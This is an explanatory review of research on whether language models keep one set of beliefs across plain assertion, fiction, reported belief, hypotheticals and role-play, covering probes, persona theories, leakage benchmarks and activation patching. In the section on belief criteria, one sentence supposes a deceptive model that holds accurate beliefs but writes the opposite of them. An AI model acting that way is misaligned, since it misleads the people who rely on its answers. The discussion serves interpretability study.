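# Do Language Models Hold One Set of Beliefs Across Fact and Fiction?

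## What "one set of beliefs" means for a language model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting, piece by piece, how a document or conversation continues. They answer questions well enough that people routinely say a model "knows" or "thinks" something. But in a novel, a debating exercise or an impersonation, a model will assert things that it denies when a user simply asks. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether a single picture of the world underlies all of these answers, or several, or none.

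Nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light, like sound, needs a medium to travel through, which they called the luminiferous aether. Physicists gave up the idea in the early twentieth century, after experiments failed to detect the aether and Einstein's special relativity made it unnecessary. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) lists "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" as a test claim for the character of Charles Darwin. The claim is false today, but Darwin or his contemporaries would likely have endorsed it. A present-day model should deny it when asked directly, but if the same model is told to play Darwin in 1882, a good performance requires it to agree.

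The *proposition*, meaning the content of the sentence, is the same in both conversations, but the *frame* differs. The frame is the setting that presents the proposition: a plain assertion, a story, a report of someone's belief, a hypothetical, or role-play. In *role-play*, the model speaks as a character rather than telling a story about one. The character whose voice and views it adopts is its *persona*. The word also covers the polite assistant that users meet by default, so a persona of sorts answers even the plain question, which is important to some of the theories below.

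### A different answer is not yet a different belief

A reader of Conan Doyle can say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, and also that no such man existed, without being confused. The philosopher David Lewis explained why in "Truth in Fiction" (1978). Statements about stories usually have an unspoken prefix, so "Holmes lived in Baker Street" is short for "In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes lived in Baker Street". For any proposition p, a person can accept both "In the story, p" and "not p" without contradiction, because the first is a claim about the story and the second is a claim about the world.

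The prefix also affects which inferences are valid. Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street, and Lewis noted that the only building at the real 221B was a bank. It does not follow that Holmes lived in a bank, because the prefix applies to the first premise but not the second. Some real facts do carry over into the fiction, though. Holmes lived nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, whether or not Doyle ever wrote so, because the stories use London's real geography.

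Lewis's rule, roughly, starts from the possible worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact. A claim p is true in the story if some of those worlds where p holds are closer to the actual world than any where p fails. Lewis also offered a second version, which measures closeness to the world as the author's community openly believed it to be. That version fits the Darwin case rather well, because the physics of 1882, including the aether, fills in whatever the script leaves out.

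So a change of answer between frames is no evidence of divided beliefs. Better evidence would be *leakage*, where a proposition accepted in one frame affects answers in another frame where it should not, as in the bank example. A model would show leakage if it played Darwin and then told a physics student that light needs an aether. The absence of leakage is less conclusive, because a model could keep the frames apart either by having one set of beliefs and a good grasp of pretence or by having two sets of beliefs that don't affect each other. This is the main reason researchers have studied models' internal workings.

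### Reading a model's activations

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" to illustrate how a language model works. The model cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of *layers*. In each layer, a mechanism called attention first moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's numbers separately. The numbers that the model computes at a layer are that layer's *activations*. The model uses the last token's activations in the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "aardvark" a low one.

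Information in such a model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activations at the end of the sentence about the aether can reflect a frame that comes before it, such as "You are Charles Darwin", but not one that comes afterwards, such as "...or so Darwin would have said", because the model has already computed them by then. The results of experiments on frames therefore depend a good deal on where the experimenter puts the frame and at which token she reads the activations.

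A frame can also enter through either the model's weights or its context. The *weights* are the numbers that define the model's computations. Developers set them in pre-training, by having the model predict huge amounts of text, and adjust them in *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The weights normally stay fixed after release. The *context* is the text available to the model in one conversation, and a standard model retains none of it in the next. An instruction to play Darwin becomes part of the context and doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning on several hundred answers in Darwin's voice does change them, and every later conversation starts from the new weights.

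The usual instrument for reading activations is the *linear probe*, a simple classifier separate from the model. It never sees the text. It receives only the activations at one token and one layer, which we can write as a vector h, and it computes a weighted sum:

score = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here w holds one weight for each activation and b is a constant. The probe converts the score to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(score) = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). For example, suppose there are only two activations instead of thousands, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A statement with activations (1.5, 0.5) scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the sigmoid converts to 0.82. A statement with activations (0.5, 1.5) scores 1 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.5, which the sigmoid converts to 0.18.

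A researcher finds w and b by running statements of known truth value through the model and recording h for each. Let y be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and let p̂ be the sigmoid's output. The researcher then chooses the w and b that minimise the sum of −[y log p̂ + (1 − y) log(1 − p̂)] over all the statements, usually with a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from memorising its examples. Sturgeon and colleagues train their probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, using the activations at each statement's final token. The vector w points along the *truth direction*, the direction in activation space that best separates the true examples from the false. A new statement's *truth score* measures how far its activation lies along this direction.

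Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing a model to judging from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. The comparison is fair as long as one remembers that a probe finds whatever separates the true training statements from the false ones, which may be something other than truth. A high truth score means only that a statement resembles the true training statements in some respect.

### When a representation counts as a belief

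Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling such a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four come in degrees.

Accuracy means that the scores should mostly be right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. The model can still have false beliefs. The reasoning comes from the philosophy of interpretation. Someone who meets a speaker of an unknown language has to begin by assuming that the speaker is right about the rain outside and the chairs in the room, and can only then discover where she is wrong. Accuracy on its own is weak evidence, however, because on any list of settled facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann retested probes by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who had used statements without negations. When they added sentences of the form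 "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which showed that the probes had not found truth.

Coherence requires a probe's scores to respect logic and meaning. If a sentence scores high, its negation should score low. Two phrasings of one proposition should score alike, and the probe should also work on compounds such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A tester can check all this without knowing the right answers. But properties other than belief can also satisfy coherence, and Herrmann and Levinstein list "sentence is true at world w" among them. This matters for fiction because a carefully built story describes a coherent world, as, very nearly, does the physics of 1882. A probe could pass every test of logical consistency while tracking what is true in whatever world the text describes, rather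 than what the model believes.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work from one subject to the next. If truth lay along one direction for cities and the opposite direction for plants, a probe could still learn both, but the representation would not be uniform. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the truth direction for affirmative statements about cities differed from the direction for negated ones, which is some evidence against uniformity in its strong form. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical condition. A model might track truth in a piecemeal way that no simple probe could capture, and it would then be hard to say anything useful about what the model believes on a new subject.

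A representation counts as a belief rather than a by-product only if the model uses it to work out what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a test in which a user is leaving the house in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. An experimenter pushes the model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper instead, it was using the representation. Real cases are harder to interpret because output depends on more than belief. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with accurate beliefs, but they would write opposite things. A model playing Darwin would also benefit from an accurate record of what people discovered after 1882, so that it could leave those discoveries out.

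A model holds one set of beliefs across frames if a single representation meets the four conditions and gives a proposition the same value whether the model asserts it, tells it in a story or speaks it in character. This goes beyond what Herrmann and Levinstein require, since their uniformity condition covers different subjects but not different frames. They also leave open how stable beliefs should be within a conversation, with good reason, since a model that changes its answer after reading a news report may have learned something. An instruction to play Darwin, however, gives it no evidence about the aether. Only a shift without new evidence counts against a single set of beliefs, so an experimenter has to make sure that her frame doesn't contain anything that looks like evidence.

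### Believing and imagining

On one influential view of belief, a representation could meet all four conditions and still not be a belief. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that minds represent the world in several ways, each with its own standard of correctness. Truth is the standard for belief but not for imagining. If I falsely believe that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, my belief is mistaken, but I make no mistake by imagining it.

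Pre-training adjusts a model's weights only to match the probabilities of words in the training text. A state inside the model does its job if it helps with that, whether or not it is true. If a simplified and inaccurate picture of the world were the most efficient way to predict the text, nothing would be wrong with that picture by the standard of pre-training. Hofweber and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that models represent the world, but still conclude that a model with only pre-training may have no beliefs. They point out that people can learn a great deal from a dictionary even though it has no knowledge itself.

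Fine-tuning may give a chatbot beliefs that the underlying text predictor lacked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and further training adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. If the raters reward truthfulness, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truthful answers, and truth can become the standard for those states.

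Herrmann and Levinstein reject a related argument, that a system with the goal of predicting sequences cannot really know anything. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet they track the truth, at least in some areas, because doing so aids fitness. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the training objective that a model does not track truth. It does not quite answer Hofweber and colleagues, who can accept that a state tracks truth, and even that it guides output, but still deny that its purpose is to be true. The two groups disagree over whether a state's role is enough to make it a belief or whether it must also have that purpose.

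The distinction applies to role-play, and it is a reason for caution before attributing false beliefs to the model. Raters presumably want true answers to plain questions and in-character answers from Darwin. If so, the model's denial of the aether should be judged by whether it is true and its affirmation by whether it fits the character, which puts the affirmation closer to imagining. But this argument rests on the model's training history, and no probe can detect a standard of correctness in a vector. An experiment can establish whether the state behind the Darwin answer *behaves* like a belief, for example by testing whether it holds up under challenge or affects answers to related questions.

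### Three hypotheses

Most proposals from researchers are close to one of three hypotheses. Few researchers hold any of the three in pure form, and their writing is more hedged than the slogans people have taken from it.

On the *single-store* hypothesis, a model has one set of beliefs, with labels for the frames in which claims are accepted. It represents "the aether carries light" as false and "Darwin accepted it" as true, and uses the second when it plays Darwin. The labels would play the role of Lewis's prefix inside the model. Sturgeon and colleagues come close to this hypothesis when they find that prompting a model to play a historical figure leaves its representation of truth largely intact, although some kinds of further training shift it. They use "belief" as shorthand for what probes and behavioural tests reveal, and do not claim that a model literally believes anything.

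The *separate-sets* hypothesis gives each persona its own beliefs. The best-known related proposal comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate the many people and characters in its training text. In one of their examples, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what David knows and Linda does not. Later training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which is the one users talk to. Marks and colleagues think it is "fraught" to ascribe beliefs to the model itself but "sensible" to ascribe them to the characters, including the Assistant.

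Marks and colleagues also compare the model to an author, which is much closer to a single set of beliefs than their remarks on belief suggest. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, perhaps the author knew better and wanted the character to err, or perhaps the author was wrong about water. The two cases differ only if the author has knowledge apart from the character's. When chatbots miscount the letters in "strawberry", Marks and colleagues attribute the error to what the underlying model does not know. Elsewhere they describe the model as possibly like an operating system, a neutral engine that runs the Assistant as a simulation and has no goals of its own, and they leave undecided how far that picture holds. The persona selection model, as formally stated, does not even commit them to one coherent Assistant. Later training yields a probability distribution over possible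 Assistants, and each conversation narrows it differently, so one model's default persona might hold somewhat different beliefs on different occasions.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers attributes *quasi-beliefs* to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. He defines quasi-belief by behaviour alone. A system quasi-believes p if an interpreter can make sense of what it does by supposing that it believes p, whether or not it has real beliefs. On this view, a thousand users who each talk to Darwin in a separate conversation are talking to a thousand entities, so there are far more quasi-believers than personas. The view is harder to apply when the model plays Darwin for part of a conversation and then drops the role. To the objection that models are too inconsistent to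 interpret at all, Chalmers answers that a core of consistency is enough. How large that core is when frames change is an empirical question.

The remaining hypothesis, *prediction-only*, is that a language model has no beliefs, only predictions that depend on context. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) says that the simulator, meaning the model together with the procedure for drawing text from it, has no beliefs. It also says that the base model has no "true authentic voice" and that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down". The paper's best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A model that agrees to think of an object keeps its answers consistent with its earlier ones without picking an object at the start. If the player asks for the object at the end and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that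 fits just as well. If it had chosen an object at the start, it would name the same one each time.

The game is limited evidence about factual belief, because nothing in the training text determines which object a model should have "thought of", so the answer can vary. The training text is nearly unanimous that Paris is in France, so regenerating that answer will give the same result under all three hypotheses. Shanahan and colleagues write mainly about the base model before fine-tuning, and Hofweber and colleagues also doubt that base models have beliefs. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model represents its characters internally, and they allow that a character can appear to have beliefs. Read strictly, their paper recommends a way of talking about models, so finding a stable truth direction would not refute it.

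A comparison by Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, supports a similar view. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* quotes it from an interview in MIT Technology Review. If page five of a book says the best food is pizza and page 17 says it is pasta, what does the book really think? Batson answers, "It's a book!" He was discussing a finding that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm the statement that they are. The comparison is a useful counter to the assumption that a real opinion lies behind every pair of conflicting answers. It is less apt in that a book's pages are finished and do not interact, whereas a model computes each answer afresh with the same weights, which may or may not contain something that all its answers draw on. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein review the main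 philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet key conditions for having internal representations. If they are right, the strongest form of the prediction-only view is hard to defend, although a model might represent many things without keeping a settled record of which are true.

### Telling the hypotheses apart

We cannot decide between these views from the model's answers alone, for the reason Lewis's prefix shows. Probes provide a second kind of evidence, but it is ambiguous too. If the truth score of the aether sentence stays low while the model plays Darwin, the model may have a single store of beliefs, or the probe may be reading the Assistant's beliefs and missing Darwin's. If the score rises, Darwin may have his own set of beliefs, or the probe may be measuring how well a sentence fits its context. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that probes may track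 something like coherence, or the likelihood of a statement appearing, instead of belief.

Interventions on the activations can help decide between the competing explanations. In *steering*, an experimenter adds a direction to a model's activations and checks whether its behaviour changes. In *ablation*, she removes a direction to test whether a behaviour depends on it. If steering along the truth direction changes the model's answer to a plain question but not its answer when playing Darwin, the two answers do not depend on that representation in the same way.

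Different hypotheses could be true of the same model in different cases. A model could keep a single store of beliefs about chemistry but have little more than context-dependent predictions about its own tastes. Fine-tuning could also split a store that a prompt leaves whole. The table shows what each hypothesis, in its pure form, predicts for a proposition such as the one about the aether.

| Hypothesis | Answers | Truth scores | Interventions |
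|---|---|---|---|
| **Single store** with labels for frames | Change with the frame and change back when it ends. Little leakage. Real facts fill the gaps that a story leaves. | Stay low for the false proposition in every frame. A separate signal carries "true in the story" or "Darwin accepts this". | Changing the stored truth value alters plain answers and any in-character answers that rely on real facts. Changing the frame signal switches the answer and leaves the truth score alone. |
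| **Separate sets** for each persona | Consistent within a persona, including under challenge and on follow-up questions. Inconsistent between personas. | Follow the persona: low for the Assistant, high for Darwin. | Changing the value for one persona leaves the others' answers alone. Switching the persona moves many related answers together. |
| **Prediction only** | Vary with wording and context even within one frame, except where the training text is nearly unanimous. | Fail to carry over to new subjects, phrasings or frames, or track how likely a sentence is in its context. | Change the answer to the question under test, with no orderly effect on other questions that depend on the same fact. |

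## How answers change when a claim is asserted, attributed to someone or told in a story

The simplest way to look for divided beliefs is to give a model the same claim in several frames, such as an assertion, a statement attributed to someone and a story, and compare its answers. This can show whether a frame affects the model's answers outside that frame, if the experimenter asks the questions at the right moment.

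### Three acceptance rates

An experimenter can test a model on a list of claims that it should recognise as false, such as the claim about the aether, and measure the share it accepts in three conditions. *Plain acceptance* is the share it accepts when asked about each claim with no preceding text. In the other two conditions, the model first reads a story that treats the claim as fact. *In-story acceptance* is the share it accepts when asked what is true in the story, and *after-story acceptance* is the share it accepts when asked about the real world.

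Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model accepts 3 of the list's 100 false claims when asked plainly, 90 inside the story and 5 after it. Given Lewis's prefix ("in the story"), the rise from 3 to 90 is almost no evidence about what the model believes. The in-story rate tests comprehension, because a model with a low rate would just be bad at reading fiction.

After-story acceptance tests unity. The story gave the model no evidence about the world, so a model with one set of beliefs should answer as it did before reading it. Leakage is the difference:

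leakage = after-story acceptance − plain acceptance = 5% − 3% = 2 percentage points

If after-story acceptance were 60%, leakage would be 57 points, and the model would be applying the story's physics to questions about the real world. In-story acceptance could be 90% whether leakage was high or low.

A two-point difference may be chance, since unrelated text in a prompt can also change a model's answers. The experimenter therefore needs a control story unrelated to the claims, and should also track each claim. If the model accepts 3 of 100 claims at first and 5 different ones afterwards, 8 answers have changed, although the acceptance rate has risen by only two points. Claims about invented cities are unsuitable for this test because they have no real-world truth value to return to. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) classes them as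 neither true nor false.

The last question is harder to word. "Does light need an aether?" might still be about the story. "In the real world, does light need an aether?" removes the doubt, but it reminds the model to stop answering from within the story, and we also want to know whether the model does that without a reminder.

### Attributed beliefs and fact-checking

Researchers have studied reports of belief more than stories. In 2024 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues built KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks about facts, knowledge and belief. Models of the time, such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, reached 86% accuracy on factual scenarios and did much worse on false ones, particularly in tasks about belief. In one task the user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is "yes" even if X is false, because the user has just said they believe it. Models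 answered "no" more often when X was false.

The peer-reviewed version of the study, which covered 24 models, came out in November 2025. The models failed to acknowledge the user's false belief, as Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports. Later work suggests that they failed because they were correcting the belief instead. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* mistakenly reports that the models failed to correct it.

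That later work is Nguyen and Salim's *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026). They tested 10 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 500 true and 500 false statements, replacing "believe" with each of 18 expressions. For each expression, they subtracted the models' accuracy on false statements from their accuracy on true ones. The gap was 50 points for "I vaguely remember", 49 for "I am certain" and 28 for "I believe". For "I seriously doubt" it was −14, so the models did better when the statement was false. The user's stated confidence made little difference until it reached 100%. The five largest models scored at least 73% when the user claimed to be 0% to 80% confident, but at 100% their accuracy on false statements fell by 18 to 48 points.

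If a model kept a separate record of the user's beliefs, the verb that introduces them should have little effect on its answers. Nguyen and Salim suggest that the verb matters because of task confusion, where the model answers whether X is true when the user asked whether she believes it. If so, the verb's effect does not necessarily show that models lack a settled record of her beliefs. Task confusion would also explain the reversed gap, because a model that checks the facts will find that the user is right to doubt a false statement, and will say yes.

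The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. One model was asked to confirm that the user supposed Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. It pointed out that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, and answered no. The models checked the facts in this way in 43% of a sample of 9,000 chains of reasoning. On false statements, they answered correctly 25% of the time when they checked the facts and 76% of the time when they didn't. The prompt might have caused both the fact-checking and the errors, so Nguyen and Salim also varied the instructions. The table shows accuracy on false statements, averaged over the 10 models.

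| Expression | No added instruction | Told to check facts | Told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

Adding one sentence about the task recovers most of the lost accuracy. With "believe", Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B went from 33% to 96%. The added sentence contains no new information about X or the user, so the model must already have been able to track the user's belief. For the four verbs in the table's top row, however, the gap between true and false statements only shrinks from about 38 points to about 14, so something else must account for the rest. Weakening the model's attention to the claim while it wrote its answer raised accuracy on false statements from 59% to 71% in Llama 3.1 8B, but did little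 or nothing for the other nine models. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models.

Task confusion is a good objection to reading KaBLE as evidence of divided beliefs. If anything, the errors suggest that the models apply one view of the First Crusade so readily that they answer from it even when asked about somebody else's view.

### Saying a sentence without asserting it

A storyteller can say false things without lying, because she does not vouch for them. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore to test whether models recognise the difference between saying something and vouching for it. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, since it can rain without my knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as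 believing it, and the second half of the sentence denies that belief. Someone who reads "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet does not present themselves as believing it, so they can add "but I don't believe that" without sounding odd.

Zheng and colleagues made Moore-style sentences ("p, but I don't believe that") from 200 propositions and asked 12 models whether a speaker called Robin made sense. Most models ranked these sentences as people do, below harmless ones ("p, but that's okay") and above contradictions ("p, but it isn't"). In another version, Robin was a pupil who read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and added that she didn't believe it. Acceptance rose by 53 points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they did not. The classroom setting alone does not explain the rise. In the same setting, acceptance of harmless sentences rose by only 6 points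 with reasoning and 15 without. For "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", where Robin read nothing aloud, acceptance changed by −4 points with reasoning and +10 without.

The models distinguish saying from asserting, at least when they judge someone else, but they do not seem to do so by reasoning about Robin's state of mind. Zheng and colleagues asked each model what Robin could say in a given situation and, separately, which situations she could be in, given what she said. The two sets of answers were inconsistent. When Robin had good evidence for p but believed the opposite, the models answered that she would assert only "not p". Yet when given the Moore sentence, they answered that the speaker might be in that same situation. In their written reasoning, the models often recalled the paradox instead of considering her state of mind. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore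 by name in more than 89% of cases.

Like in-story acceptance, this is evidence about comprehension. If a model knows that Robin can read a sentence aloud without believing it, the model has some of what it needs to narrate a false claim without accepting it. But Zheng and colleagues asked only about Robin, not whether the gate was closed.

### Leakage from a frame into plain answers

Few researchers have taken all three measurements on the same propositions with a story as one of the frames. There is more work on internal truth scores. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), these scores shift far less after openly fictional stories than after role-played conversations. For answers, the closest to a paired test is EoBench, from *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* by Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026). It compares assertions,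 suppositions, counterfactuals and reports of belief, but has no story frame.

Du and colleagues took 3,462 facts, swapped in a wrong answer for each, and phrased the result in 19 ways. A prompt might read "The capital of France is London", "Suppose London is the capital of France" or "My brother believes the capital of France is London". Two plain questions follow: is Paris the capital of France, and is London? The model counts as following the prompt only if it says no to Paris and yes to London, and as keeping to its own knowledge only if it says the reverse. The measure is

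context-following rate = C / (C + M)

where C is the number of cases in which the model follows the prompt and M the number in which it keeps to what it knew. Du and colleagues also discard any fact that a model gets wrong without the added sentence. Plain acceptance is therefore zero by design, and the rate measures leakage directly.

Across the 16 models in the final analysis, counterfactuals and belief reports were significantly less persuasive than a random ranking would predict. This is desirable, since neither gives a model much reason to think that, say, London is the capital of France. Suppositions were more persuasive than a random ranking would predict, as were commands to remember the claim and appeals to authority. Taken at face value, this means that hypotheticals affect the models' answers to plain questions.

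A sceptic could question the high rate for suppositions. After "Suppose London is the capital of France", most people would take "Is London the capital of France?" as part of the supposition and answer yes, since nothing in the prompt ends it. A report of what the speaker's brother believes doesn't have this ambiguity, because a question about France is plainly not about the brother. The low rate for belief reports is therefore better evidence that models can keep such claims separate from fact than the high rate for suppositions is that they cannot.

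In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make it somewhat clearer where the frame ends, but models still often carry its claims into answers about the real world. Each of the 3,500 items in their FakeContext-Bench presents a false rule from a field such as physics or history, gives several worked examples that follow the rule, and ends with a question that calls for the real answer. There are hints in the wording that the rule is someone's personal theory or an unsupported revision, but it is never called false. The *reality rate* is the share of real answers among those that match either reality or the false rule. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55%, the best of six frontier models, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 14%.

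Those figures have no baseline without the false rule, so they don't measure leakage in the strict sense. Li and colleagues did test a set of Qwen3 base models with the material removed. Removing the statement of the theory raised the reality rate by 8 points on average, removing the worked examples raised it by 30, and removing both raised it by 44. The examples evidently account for most of the drop. But worked examples are also a standard way to show a model what kind of answer the user wants, so task confusion may contribute here too. Further training on cases where the rule did and did not apply improved the models' real-world accuracy by 9 points on average, which suggests that they can learn to tell which rule applies to a question.

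### Leakage from the real world into a frame

A model can also rely on real-world knowledge that a story or supposition has overruled. Some real facts do belong in a story, since Lewis's account uses them to fill in what the story leaves out. Suppositions also depend on real facts. For example, if Paris were in Italy, the Eiffel Tower would be in Italy too. To work this out, a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France while keeping the fact that the tower is in Paris.

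*Counterfactual reasoning* (2022) gave five early models sentences such as "if cats were vegetarian, cats would eat..." and compared the probabilities of "carrots" and "fish". The models shifted towards the hypothetical answer. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2024) found that some models could accept a plain statement that contradicted their knowledge, but that hypotheticals still caused trouble. Given the text "The Deutsche Mark may be the currency of Germany now", a model should reply that the text does not settle what the currency is. Some answered "Euro" from memory, but more often models ignored the "may" or "if" and treated the hypothetical as a fact. That mistake made up about half of all errors on texts that did not simply affirm something.

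*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) uses questions that require a further step of inference. For example, one item states that heavy rain makes deserts expand and asks whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti. GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored 90% or more when the premise agreed with what they knew, but close to 50%, the rate for random guessing, when the premise contradicted it. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples barely helped. Some of the questions may be at fault, since a reader could reasonably doubt that cacti thrive in heavy rain even if it makes deserts expand. Both models are also much weaker than today's best. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) still describes a return to real-world assumptions as a common failure, but it relies on studies from 2025.

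*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests newer models for a related error, in which a character uses facts from the scene that it couldn't know. Zhang gives a model everything that happens in a scene, along with a record of what its character can hear and understand. In one scene, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics talking in Spanish about a mirror in the warehouse. When a companion asks what they said, the model, playing the character, mentions the mirror. To account for lucky guesses, Zhang pairs each scene with a second version that has a different object and place. The score is the share of replies that name the secret from the model's own scene minus the share that name the secret from the other version.

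Across 11 open-weight models, the score was 67 points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72 for speech out of earshot. In one foreign-language scene, the character said it couldn't understand a word and then mentioned the parking lot that the speaker had talked about. The models' ignorance of what the character could understand does not explain the foreign-language result. When asked out of character, ten of the 11 models correctly said whether the character could understand the speech in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes where they answered correctly, the score was 68.

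This may partly be task confusion again, with the model answering the companion's question. The score was 82 when the companion asked what the speakers had said, but it was still 50 when she asked only what to do next. The secrets also influenced where characters chose to search. Adding a sentence saying that the character did not speak the language lowered the score by 33 points, but six of the models stayed between 39 and 69. Nguyen and Salim's instruction worked much better.

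These leaks are hard to explain under a strong version of the separate-sets hypothesis. If each character had its own beliefs, a character who missed a conversation should be unable to repeat what was said in it. The models behave more as if all characters draw on the same information and a separate, unreliable process filters what each one says. The models leaked nearly as much when they wrote the same line as the scene's author, so speaking in character is not the main cause.

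Five of six proprietary models leaked almost nothing in the main test, scoring 9 points or less. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, dropped from 26 points to 3 in the foreign-language scenes when it used more reasoning effort. But a low score in one format does not guarantee a low score in another. Gemma-4-31B never leaked unheard speech in one version of the test. When Zhang changed only the layout of the scene record, its score rose to 62 points, and on a fresh set of scenes the same change raised it from 0 to 96.

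## How a model keeps a story's facts apart from real ones in the same text

In Zhang's scenes, the models repeated things their characters could not have heard, as if all the characters drew on the same information and an unreliable filter decided what each could say. A model's answers alone cannot confirm that it works this way. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, looked for a similar arrangement inside small language models, using texts as simple as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." A final clause mentions the cup again without specifying reality or the painting.

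To answer questions about both frames, a model has to match each colour to its frame. Steele and colleagues conclude that models store both colours in the same way and select the one that applies only when a question arrives. The alternative would be to attach the frame to each colour during reading, storing something like "green, in the painting". On their account, a *value slot* at the colour word holds the colour without marking its frame, and a *router* at the question selects which frame's colour the model reads out. Both terms refer to a few directions in activation space, not to separate components of the network.

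Linguists disagree about whether to expect one such mechanism or several. Formal semanticists treat beliefs, hypotheticals, tense and fiction separately, because each permits different inferences. Gilles Fauconnier argued that they all involve one operation, in which a speaker opens a "mental space" and assigns values inside it. Steele and colleagues therefore used nine kinds of frame: a painting, a movie, a dream, a belief, reported speech, the past, yesterday, a hypothetical and a possibility.

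They began with linear probes on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about three billion weights. At the last mention of the cup, the probes identified the real colour 96% of the time and the painted colour 94%, compared with 25% for guessing. But when the text also described a second object, such as a bowl, a probe at the cup's token read the cup's colours only 7 percentage points more accurately than the bowl's, and this gap vanished after about 16 sentences of filler. Steele and colleagues infer that the model looks up the colour in the earlier text when it needs it, instead of carrying a record of the cup forward. Because probes cannot show which information the model uses, their main experiments are interventions.

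### Swapping activations between two texts

In an *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, an experimenter runs a model on two texts, a base and a source. She copies some activations from the source run into the same place in the base run. If the base text has a blue cup and the source text has a red one, and the model's answer about the cup changes from blue to red, the copied activations carried the colour.

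The hard part is choosing what to copy. Copying every activation at a token moves everything that the model computed there, and a single activation rarely corresponds to a single property. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only if both are 1. It computes two activations:

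h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It answers yes if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero, which gives the right answer in all four cases. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). If h₁ stood for the first input, copying it from the source run into the base run should change the answer to yes, just as changing the base input to (1, 1) would. But h₁ is 0.60 in the source run and h₂ is 0.94 in the base run, so 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and the answer is still no.

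The swap fails because the network spreads each input over both activations. The activations h₁ and h₂ are the inputs x₁ and x₂ rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating them back recovers x₁ and x₂. The experimenter can then copy the first coordinate from the source run, keep the second, and rotate forward again. This gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, for a total of 0.08, and the network outputs yes.

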